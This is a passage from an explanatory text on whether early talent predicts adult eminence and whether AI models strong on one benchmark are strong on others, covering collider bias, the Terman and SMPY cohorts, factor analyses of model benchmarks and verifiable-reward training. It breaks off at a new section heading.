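| Elite American university (5%) | Top 5% of earners | 15% | 2.6% | 100% |

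The percentages can be very misleading. For example, about 44% of the elite schools' former pupils became top earners, compared with the 5% we would expect by chance. But given the sizes of the two groups, this is an overlap of only 8%, so they count as 92% different.

The figure for childhood ability is close to chance. If both parts of the calculation used the same population, an overlap that rounds to 1% would mean only 3% to 9% of the most able children became top earners. But Güllich and colleagues combined a follow-up of 2,329 gifted American children with a separate data set of about 3.9 million people, so small mismatches between the two could change the result a lot. They also measured salaries in the mid-thirties, when some future surgeons have only just finished training. Semafor's *Late bloomers tend to outperform child prodigies, study says* (2026) mentions a 2023 study in which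 gifted young people went on to earn more than average.

Sport and chess have less obvious limits on the overlap. Junior championships are held every year or two in several age groups, while a senior athlete may compete for ten years or more. One senior championship can therefore include former finalists from about 30 junior championships, as Güllich and colleagues pointed out in 2023, and they can't all succeed again. In chess, the later review followed 77 children from the under-14 top ten and looked back at 26 adults from the senior top ten. In a single generation with those numbers, at most 26 of the 77 children, or about a third, could reach the senior top ten.

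Under the chess measure, a child ranked eleventh in the world also counts the same as one who has never played. Güllich and colleagues cite the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as less remarkable when young. A reader of The Common Reader objected that Anand played for India's senior team at 15, won the national championship at 16 and became a grandmaster at 18. Few people would call him a late bloomer, though he may not have been among the very best 13-year-olds.

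### How much likelier a top child is to succeed

Junior internationals are much more likely than other young athletes to become senior internationals. Güllich and colleagues report an odds ratio of 49, from seven samples totalling 1.8 million athletes. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 18% of junior internationals succeed as seniors, an odds ratio of 49 implies that about 0.45% of other young athletes do, which makes junior internationals about 40 times as likely to succeed.

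These figures fit together in an imaginary group of 100,000 young athletes:

| | Junior internationals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of athletes | 950 | 99,050 |
| Later senior internationals | 171 | 438 |
| Success rate | 18% | 0.44% |

Of the 609 senior internationals, 438 (72%) come from the group with the much lower success rate, because that group is about a hundred times larger.

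In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis accused the paper of the base-rate fallacy, in this case not accounting for how many more ordinary young athletes there are. He put elite young performers' advantage at 40 times, close to the 41 above. He also admitted that the paper includes this point, so his complaint is mostly about emphasis.

Base rates matter more for the paper's advice. Güllich and colleagues write that being a top performer early is not a sensible criterion for choosing children with long-term potential. But a coach who gave all 950 places to junior internationals would end up with 171 future senior internationals, while one who gave them to other athletes at random would end up with about four. Güllich and colleagues suggest looking instead for children who are above average but not at the top, and who practise several disciplines. To test whether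 this works better, a study would have to choose some children by each rule and follow both groups.

The paper better supports advice to allow late entry, because a training programme that admits only junior stars and takes no one later will miss most future champions.

### Whether early success is a bad sign among the best

Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had done worse when young than those just below it. They compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 national-class ones, and 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who hadn't won. In both cases the more successful group started out behind. In chess, players who had ranked in the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14.

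Critics soon suggested that this was collider bias, the effect that made mathematics and writing look opposed among the admitted college students in the earlier example. Michel Nivard simulated a population in which early and adult performance were positively related and both helped people get into the elite. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes him as saying that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association", meaning that the relation turns negative if we look only at the elite.

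This explanation depends on early performance affecting who gets into the sample. If researchers choose people only by adult performance, the relation shrinks but shouldn't reverse. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at 0.3. By the formula in the earlier chapter, adults at +4 were at +1.2 on average as children, and adults at +3.5 were at +1.05, so the better adults were still slightly better as children. A commenter at The Common Reader similarly said that researchers can safely start with elite adults and look back, or start with children and look forward, but shouldn't select people on both early and adult performance.

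It is harder to say whether Güllich and colleagues selected people on both early and later performance, and the answer may differ between fields. Scientists can get a Nobel nomination for brilliant early work or for later work, so nominees without a great later discovery will tend to be the ones with brilliant early work. Athletes may keep a place in a national squad partly because of their junior results, which would raise the share of former young stars in the national-class group. Either effect would produce the reversal Nivard describes.

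In chess, the researchers chose players by adult ranking alone, so collider bias is a weaker explanation. But they had only 15 players in one group and nine in the other. If ratings at 14 had a standard deviation of 150 points, a gap of at least 62 points in either direction would appear by chance about a third of the time. The players also grew up in different decades, and the more recent ones had computers to train with as children.

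Güllich and colleagues argued that range restriction and regression toward the mean couldn't explain why early and peak performance were negatively related, or why different factors predicted success for juniors and adults. They are right that neither effect would normally turn a positive relation into a negative one. But they don't discuss collider bias in the main text, and collider bias can reverse a relation in this way.

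A 2026 preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, extends the criticism with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. It reports that selection alone can make a helpful factor look useless or harmful among world-class adults. Because people can reach the top in several ways, an athlete who started slowly and still got there probably had some other advantage, such as an excellent coach or a late growth spurt. In the chess and athletics data, the size of these distortions depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

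Most adult stars weren't the top-ranked children, and the comparisons among elite adults may describe those adults accurately, but these comparisons don't show that early success harms later careers. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) makes the same distinction for parents, accepting that late developers are common at the top but rejecting slogans such as "Early success hurts you".

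### Trying several fields first

The review's most popular finding is that world-class adults had practised a wider range of things. The best evidence comes from sport. *Predictors of Junior Versus Senior Elite Performance are Opposite* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2022) combined 71 reports on 9,241 athletes. World-class adults had started their main sport later than national-class adults, practised it less, improved more slowly at first and done more coached practice in other sports. The average differences were between 0.23 and 0.50 standard deviations. The pattern was the opposite among juniors, where the better performers had started earlier and specialised more. Informal games with friends made almost no difference at either age.

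Even the largest of these differences leaves a lot of overlap. With a gap of half a standard deviation, about 31% of world-class athletes would have done less practice in other sports than the average national-class athlete. Most of the data came from interviews or questionnaires in which athletes recalled their childhoods, and 78% of the athletes were European.

Güllich and colleagues found similar differences in science (0.58 standard deviations) and music (0.39), but much of that evidence isn't about childhood. Some of the science data come from the biography search described in the previous chapter, which looked at arts and crafts hobbies that scientists had as adults. The music result comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. An opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written a lot in various genres, and less successful if the composer had written many operas of the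 same kind. That may be useful to an established composer, but it is weak evidence about whether a child who plays the violin should take up another instrument.

The review offers three possible explanations for the benefit of breadth. Children who try several things may be more likely to find the one that suits them. They may also become better at learning in general, or avoid the injuries and exhaustion that end some careers. The first and third explanations are plausible even if skills don't transfer between activities. The second would be far transfer if the activities have little in common, and the experiments with chess and music lessons give little reason to expect much far transfer.

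World-class athletes could also include many late starters even if breadth doesn't help at all, because very talented people can succeed despite starting late. Someone who spends years on other sports and takes up rowing at 17 has less time to reach the top, and will probably succeed only with exceptional talent for rowing. To test whether breadth itself helps, researchers could randomly assign young athletes to one sport or several and follow all of them, including those who drop out. Even a clear result for sport might not apply to other fields. A violinist commenting at The Common Reader says that nearly every serious player starts very young because the technique has to form early, in which case there would be few late starters to study.

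### Terman's gifted children

Studies that choose people in childhood and follow them into adulthood avoid the bias of choosing people because they succeeded as adults. The best known began in 1921, when the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman set out to find California's brightest schoolchildren. Teachers nominated pupils, and Terman's assistants tested them. The study eventually included 1,528 participants, most with an IQ of at least 135, roughly the top 1% or 2%.

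Many of the children Terman studied did very well as adults. He reported in 1954 that by about age 40, the roughly 800 men in the group had published 67 books and more than 1,400 scientific and professional articles, and held more than 150 patents. Seventy-eight had earned a PhD or a similar degree. He estimated that most of these numbers were 10 to 30 times as high as they would be for 800 randomly chosen men of the same age. The women had fewer career opportunities, so their records are weaker evidence of what early ability can lead to.

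Nobody in Terman's group won a Nobel Prize, but two boys his team tested and rejected did. They were William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, a physicist who helped develop the theory that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs. The absence of laureates in the group is almost no evidence that IQ tests can't identify genius, although people often tell the story to show this. If one American child in a million from that generation won a Nobel Prize in science, and Terman's children were a hundred times as likely to win one, the expected number of winners among the 1,528 would still be only 0.15. The two rejected boys do show, however, that a strict cutoff can exclude people who will do great work.

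The children Terman studied had advantages besides high IQ. Their teachers had already noticed them, they often came from comfortable families, and Terman wrote letters of recommendation for some of them. A random sample of men of the same age is therefore a poor comparison, because part of the difference in achievement would have existed even if IQ had no effect.

Terman also compared the 150 most successful men in the group with the 150 least successful. Their childhood IQs differed only slightly, but the successful men were rated much higher for persistence and self-confidence. Intelligence may still have mattered, because everyone in the comparison had scored very high, and according to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, such a narrow range can hide the links between people's traits and their skill. The men's success may also have raised their ratings, since it's easier to seem confident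 when a career is going well.

### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

A later study, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, used a harder test that could separate very able children from one another. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It found participants mainly by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for students about to enter university. Camilla Benbow, who later led the study with David Lubinski, explains in Schweizer Monat's *Talent is found everywhere* that the researchers wanted children who could solve a mathematical problem before anyone had taught them how. The study has followed more than 5,000 people in several groups, including one recruited as graduate students.

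The largest follow-up, which Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell published in 2014, covered 1,650 people who had tested in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and held 681 patents.

A smaller group of 320 had scored in the top one in 10,000 in either mathematics or verbal reasoning before age 13. By 38, about 44% of them had a doctorate, counting degrees in medicine and law. Under 2% of the general population has one, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021). A group of 259 equally able children from a similar programme at Duke University did nearly as well. By age 40, 37% had a doctorate, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held a patent, according to a 2016 paper by Matthew Makel and colleagues.

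These rates are exceptionally high, but most of the children still didn't earn a doctorate, and more than nine in ten of the Duke group didn't get tenure. A doctorate is also far more common than the eminence that Güllich and colleagues studied. Some of the children's success may be due to the programmes, which offered some of them faster courses, and to families willing to enter a 12-year-old for a university admissions test.

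The study also addresses whether extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1%, into four groups by their combined SAT scores at 13. They compared the groups' achievements more than 25 years later, such as doctorates and scientific publications, and concluded that there is no such threshold. Terman's comparison could easily have missed the effect of extra ability, because his test distinguished less well among the highest scorers and he sorted men by a general judgement of their success.

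A child's combined score helped predict how much they would achieve, and ability tilt, the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores, helped predict the field. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow showed this in 2007 with 2,409 participants, who by then had 817 patents and 93 books between them. Participants who had been relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to hold a patent or an academic post in science or engineering, while those who had been relatively stronger verbally were more likely to have published a novel or to hold a post in the humanities. Tilt also predicted the fields of the Duke group, even though nearly all of them, as children, had reasoned far better than a typical PhD holder in both mathematics and language.

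## Whether AI models strong in one field are strong in others

How well one impressive score predicts an AI model's other abilities depends on how strongly scores on different tasks correlate across models. Researchers have measured this in samples of 19 to more than 4,000 models, and nearly all the correlations are positive. A model that does better than others at mathematics usually does better at coding and science questions too. Part of the reason is that bigger and newer models tend to do better at everything. The correlations cover only tasks that have benchmarks.

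### Factor analysis on a small table

Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations between them, which is too many to take in at a glance. *Factor analysis* summarises such a set of correlations with a few dimensions, or just one. Here are some invented scores, in percent, for five models on three benchmarks:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 |
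| C | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 |

We first correlate each pair of columns. Every column averages 50. In units of ten points, the models differ from that average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in mathematics and by −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1 in coding. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives 8, and the squared differences in each column add up to 10, so the correlation between mathematics and coding is r = 8/10 = 0.8. The picture scores correlate at 0.6 with both mathematics and coding.

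Next we look for the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures the most variation. Give each benchmark a weight of 1, then replace each weight with the sum of that benchmark's correlations, counting 1 for its correlation with itself:

mathematics: 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4

coding: 0.8 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.4

pictures: 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2

The next round repeats the calculation, but multiplies each correlation by the current weight of the benchmark it refers to. After a few rounds the weights settle into the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.90, and each further round multiplies all of them by 2.34. Dividing 2.34 by three, the number of benchmarks, shows that the weighted sum captures 78% of the variation.

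Last, we read the *loadings*, the correlations between each benchmark and the weighted sum. They are 0.91 for both mathematics and coding, and 0.82 for pictures. All three are high, so the sum works well as a general score, with D at the top and A at the bottom. But it doesn't show that C is average at mathematics and coding and the worst of the five at pictures.

The first dimension captures some of the variation even in random numbers. To estimate how much, researchers shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first dimension captured 90% of the variation in the actual scores, but it captured more than 41% in only one of every twenty shuffles.

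Strictly speaking, this calculation is *principal component analysis*, which treats all variation as shared. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term, so a confusing answer format in one test doesn't distort the estimate of general ability. The two methods usually give similar results, but their percentages are not exactly comparable.

### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together they accounted for 82% of the variation in performance. The sample of models was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly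 by the usual standards.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They thought "achievement" was a better name for the general factor than "intelligence", because the tests seemed to measure acquired knowledge and skill more than the ability to solve new problems.

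These results contradict each other less than the *ADELE technical blog* suggests. The blog attributes the contradiction to the lack of a set of tests broad enough to cover everything relevant about AI. Psychologists needed decades to develop such a set for people. But the three factors that Burnell and colleagues identified correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so models that were strong on one tended to be strong on the others. Three correlated factors and one general factor can therefore describe much the same data.

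### Larger and newer samples

Later studies have also found a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six domains of creativity and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation.

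The 90% figure in *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* comes from five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 correlations between pairs were positive, averaging 0.82. The most striking exception was in a different set of six, where a coding test (HumanEval) and a hard knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) had a correlation of only 0.04.

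The paper's correlation of 0.04 suggests that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, but only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. With so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7 could easily produce that result. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so the models tested on it probably all did well on HumanEval, and that narrow range of scores would have lowered the correlation.

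The "fall" in the title is a drop in the general factor's share, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. The paper attributes this to developers specialising. With so few models, the drop could be due to chance, and by the paper's own account, its formal test for a turning point does not separate changes in structure from the steady improvement of models over time.

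The paper also looks for hidden trade-offs by subtracting the general factor and correlating what is left. The ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven are negative, but the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. Because the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on some must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks of similar leftover spread, this forces an average correlation of about −1/4. The remaining positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

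### Release date and size

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Its *Benchmark correlations* warns that these figures are too high because the sample spans several years, a problem explained in an earlier chapter.

*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* corrects for time by measuring how much better or worse each model did than its release date would predict. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After the correction, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so time inflates the general factor but does not fully explain it.

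Kearns suspects that the general factor is largely a stand-in for the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks, most of them short reasoning problems. The tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and at 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters.

A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variation. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and used an S-shaped curve to relate ability to scores. The dominant factor split into two large ones, explaining 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the original was an illusion created by size. The thesis's own results undermine this conclusion. An analysis with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split must have come mostly from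 the curve. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers that more than 4,000 models gave to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and reliably with model size, as did the separate factor for MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test. The separate factors for graduate science, mixed reasoning and following instructions hardly changed with size, so larger models did better on those tests almost entirely because of the general factor.

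Hardy and colleagues also report that the factor for "soft reasoning", which involves problems such as murder mysteries, declines slightly as models get larger. Their table instead shows a slight, unreliable rise, so this is little evidence of a trade-off. Hardy and colleagues, Kearns, and Ilić and Gignac all used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so their results don't independently confirm one another. The leaderboard also covers only open models, which excludes the leading closed ones.

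Size accounts for much of the general factor, but this doesn't make predictions from one field to another less accurate. If all we know about a model is its high mathematics score, the score is evidence that the model is large and well trained, and therefore probably good at other things. If we already know its size, the score adds less information, and the right correlation to use is the lower one that accounts for size.

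An AI model that is two standard deviations above others of its date in mathematics has an expected score 1.4 standard deviations above average on another benchmark, based on the average correlation of 0.71. Under the normal model from the earlier chapter, it has about a 98% chance of being above average on that benchmark and about a 20% chance of being at least two standard deviations above. Kearns found a correlation of 0.48 after removing the effect of size. At that correlation, a model two standard deviations above average for its size has an expected score about one standard deviation above on another benchmark, with an 86% chance of being above average for its size and a 12% chance of being at least two standard deviations above.

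It is harder to predict which models will rank at the very top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, their ranking had a 0.86 correlation with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed in the top 1%. With that correlation, about half would have stayed if both sets of scores followed the normal curve. People who submit models compete for first place, so luck and tuning for particular benchmarks may matter most at the top.

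### A second dimension

The general factor looks weaker when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025, analyses benchmarks that include video questions, computer games and office work as well as mathematics and coding. The first dimension captured about half the variation in scores. This figure is approximate because many scores were missing and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models.

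A second dimension was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at *agentic* tasks (those requiring a series of actions, such as operating a computer) but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the dimension's name, "Claudiness". OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

Epoch AI asks why the general dimension exists and describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But if a model with a high general score were given a task that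 no developer had worked on, it should do well in the deep world, while there is no reason to expect this in the contingent world.

Epoch AI counts the second dimension as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual task absent from the models' training data follow the general dimension. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what was in that data.

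### What a general factor leaves out

Correlations describe differences between models and don't measure how well the models do as a group. Suppose we give the five invented models a fourth test, on following a moving object through a crowded film, and they score 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 4%. People pass this test 95% of the time.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Pictures | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
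| A | 30 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 | 4 |
| *Correlation with film* | *0.9* | *0.9* | *0.7* | |

All five models score between 1% and 5% on the film test. Yet adding this test to the other three raises the general factor's share of the variance from 78% to 82%, and the film test has the highest loading of the four, at 0.97. Raising every film score by 90 points, to between 91% and 95%, would change neither the share nor the loading. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when every model is very weak in the same area.

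If all five models scored zero on the film test, their scores would not vary and so could not correlate with scores on other tests. A researcher would have to drop the test from the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories in the earlier chapter's list of ten abilities, so a factor analysis of those two and other models with the same score could not include that ability.

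Haznitrama and colleagues found something close to the film example in real models. They gave ten models from 2025 a game in which a token is hidden in one of eight boxes. The player opens boxes one at a time until they find the token, which then moves to a box it hasn't been in yet. A perfect score is 1, and wasted moves lower the score. On the version with pictures, people playing from memory averaged 0.96, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs, even though the models had a full record of earlier moves. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 on that version, but several other models scored close to zero on a harder one with twelve boxes and two tokens.

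The combined score on this game and two other psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. General capability therefore predicted quite well which models would do better, but not how badly some would do. One of the tests, a set of visual puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but this figure is based on at most ten models and is consistent with a true correlation as high as 0.68.

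These studies also leave out tasks that have no benchmark. They all use tests that somebody thought worth writing and could score, which favours questions with definite answers. If a model's general score is high, we can expect it to do well on a new test of the same sort. But we can infer little from the correlations about whether it can calm an angry customer or run a building site until someone measures such abilities across many models.

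The general factor also doesn't work as a common scale for models and people. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) includes people as test-takers alongside models. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles, while educated non-specialists get only 22% on a four-choice test of graduate science, where guessing would give 25%. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of models and people can fit both tests.

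The lab replaced the single scale with four, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale did. As of September 2026, they placed the best models above every group of human experts in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. These results depend on strong assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. For example, the lab had to assume that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Four of the lab's ten runs also placed the human groups differently.

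### Whether one number is enough

Epoch AI holds that a single number is a good summary of how models compare. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, and a set of curves converts an index value back into the expected score on each benchmark. The index can therefore compare old and new models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Its median correlation with the benchmarks it includes is 0.90, though its correlation with one of them is only 0.46. These correlations are partly due to each benchmark helping to determine the index.

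Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure generality directly. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over all the tasks in some environment:

generality of model M = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. The definition doesn't assume that any fixed set of tests represents all the others, or that one hidden ability produces the scores.

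One argument for aiming for breadth rather than a general ability uses a story about three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three games, and it learns them all. The second decides that handball and badminton are the games that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but the games make incompatible demands. The story shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a general ability, but not that this works better, because the first engineer succeeds by knowing about polo in advance.

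Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of tasks. One solves all the easier tasks and none of the harder ones, while the other solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty. We would know when to trust the first model but not the second. They therefore propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring generality as 1 divided by the spread of the curve, so a smaller spread means a more general model.

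The formula for generality can rate a more capable model as less general. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but it counts as less general because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulties. A measure of how sharply success drops off as difficulty rises would suit the formula's purpose better. The basic definition also requires someone to choose Q, the tasks people are expected to meet, and a model can look broad or narrow depending on that choice.

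The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this problem has no solution. They call a system generally intelligent if it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weigh them. For any formula for overall intelligence, another that is about as plausible will therefore give a very different answer. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make.

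The choice of weights matters less when scores in different fields are highly correlated. In the first invented table, doubling the weight on pictures leaves D and E at the top and only swaps B and C further down. A person added to that table with scores of 20% in mathematics, 20% in coding and 95% on pictures would average 45% with equal weights and come third of six, well behind D and E. If pictures counted four times as much as each of the other fields, the person would average 70% and come first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strong for comparing AI systems with people, but weaker for comparing AI models with one another on existing benchmarks, where the correlations are high enough for many sets of weights to give similar rankings.

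They conclude that neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant score on one kind of task can settle how broad a system's abilities are. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Yet when image-recognition programs make errors such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test may go with wider abilities in people but not in machines.

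One result is not enough to establish that a model is broadly capable, but it can be evidence for or against it. Given the correlations above, an outstanding mathematics score is good evidence that a model will beat most models released around the same time on other benchmarks. An odd error on a single question is much weaker evidence against broad ability, because even the best models make some.

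## Why AI ability is uneven and when training carries over

How an AI system acquired an impressive ability is a clue to what else it can do. One system may play chess well because engineers built chess knowledge into it, and another because it learned from practice or from reading.

### Systems built for one task

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. This was a reasonable guess when the only good chess players were people.

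Deep Blue built an enormous tree of possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each branch with a formula that combined thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Then it worked backwards through the tree, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Special chips let it examine up to about 200 million positions a second.

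This kind of search works in principle for many two-player games. But engineers and grandmasters had designed Deep Blue's formula for judging who was ahead around chess, and much of it was built into the chips, so even draughts would have required a new machine. Go was harder still, because a player has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for judging its positions. Although Deep Blue's victory was good evidence of its engineers' skill, it was hardly any evidence that the machine could do much besides play chess.

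Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of chess and played against itself. For each position, its neural network estimated who would win and which moves were worth examining. Training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results of the games, and its suggested moves closer to those ranked highest by a longer search. After a few hours it was beating Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

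DeepMind used almost the same method to train AlphaZero to champion level at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go, so the method was much broader than any system it produced. After AlphaZero's success at chess, it was reasonable to expect DeepMind to do well at other board games, but there was little reason to expect success at tasks without exact rules and a clear winner.

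### How language models practise

A language model is different because a single network does many tasks. After initial training on text, developers usually train it further in one of two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate worked solutions word by word. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The reward is *verifiable* if a program can check the attempt automatically. A common version works like this:

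1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program gives each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in the solutions with positive scores more likely and the words in the others less likely.
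5. It repeats this with thousands of problems.

If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always. The program checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number is rewarded as much as a sound argument.

Conversation has no answer key, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, on people's preferences between answers and use its scores as the reward.

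### Karpathy's explanation

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that AI ability is uneven because only some tasks can be checked automatically. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and coding meet these conditions. On other tasks, models have to improve by imitation or by generalising from what they have practised, and he expects progress there to lag behind.

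In an April 2026 talk, Karpathy added that ability also depends on what laboratories choose to include in training, often for commercial reasons. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach mentions Karpathy's example of models that are superb at code but give silly advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him contrasting ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's best paid coding agent. Those are different models, so the contrast is weak evidence of how uneven either one is.

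Developers do seem to concentrate on fields where they can check answers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) ranks 22 fields by how people verify answers, and counts 55 projects in which an AI system improves itself using feedback. The count more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 additions was in the two groups of fields where answers are hardest to check. However, models did not perform worst in those two groups. The survey therefore supports Karpathy's account of where models are trained more than his account of where they perform well.

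Some failures show that a task being easy to check isn't enough to make models good at it. Counting objects in a picture is easy to check, since a program can draw pictures with a known number of objects, yet miscounting was a common error among the leading models that took Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Karpathy's second factor can explain this if laboratories haven't bothered to train models to count. But outsiders seldom know what is in the training data, so almost any failure could be explained this way after the fact.

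Testing the explanation requires predictions made in advance. It would count against the explanation if a model barely improved at counting objects after heavy training on that task, or if models made rapid progress on a task that nobody could score and that had little in common with anything in training.

Tasks that were once uncheckable can also become checkable. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a method in which a model invents tasks, solves them and learns to judge the answers, without outside data. The method raised average scores on checkable tasks by 9.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 7.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it beat two earlier methods without a learned judge, which gained only 1 to 3 points. If learned judges keep improving, models will have to rely on generalisation or imitation for fewer tasks.

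### Whether mathematical training improves other abilities

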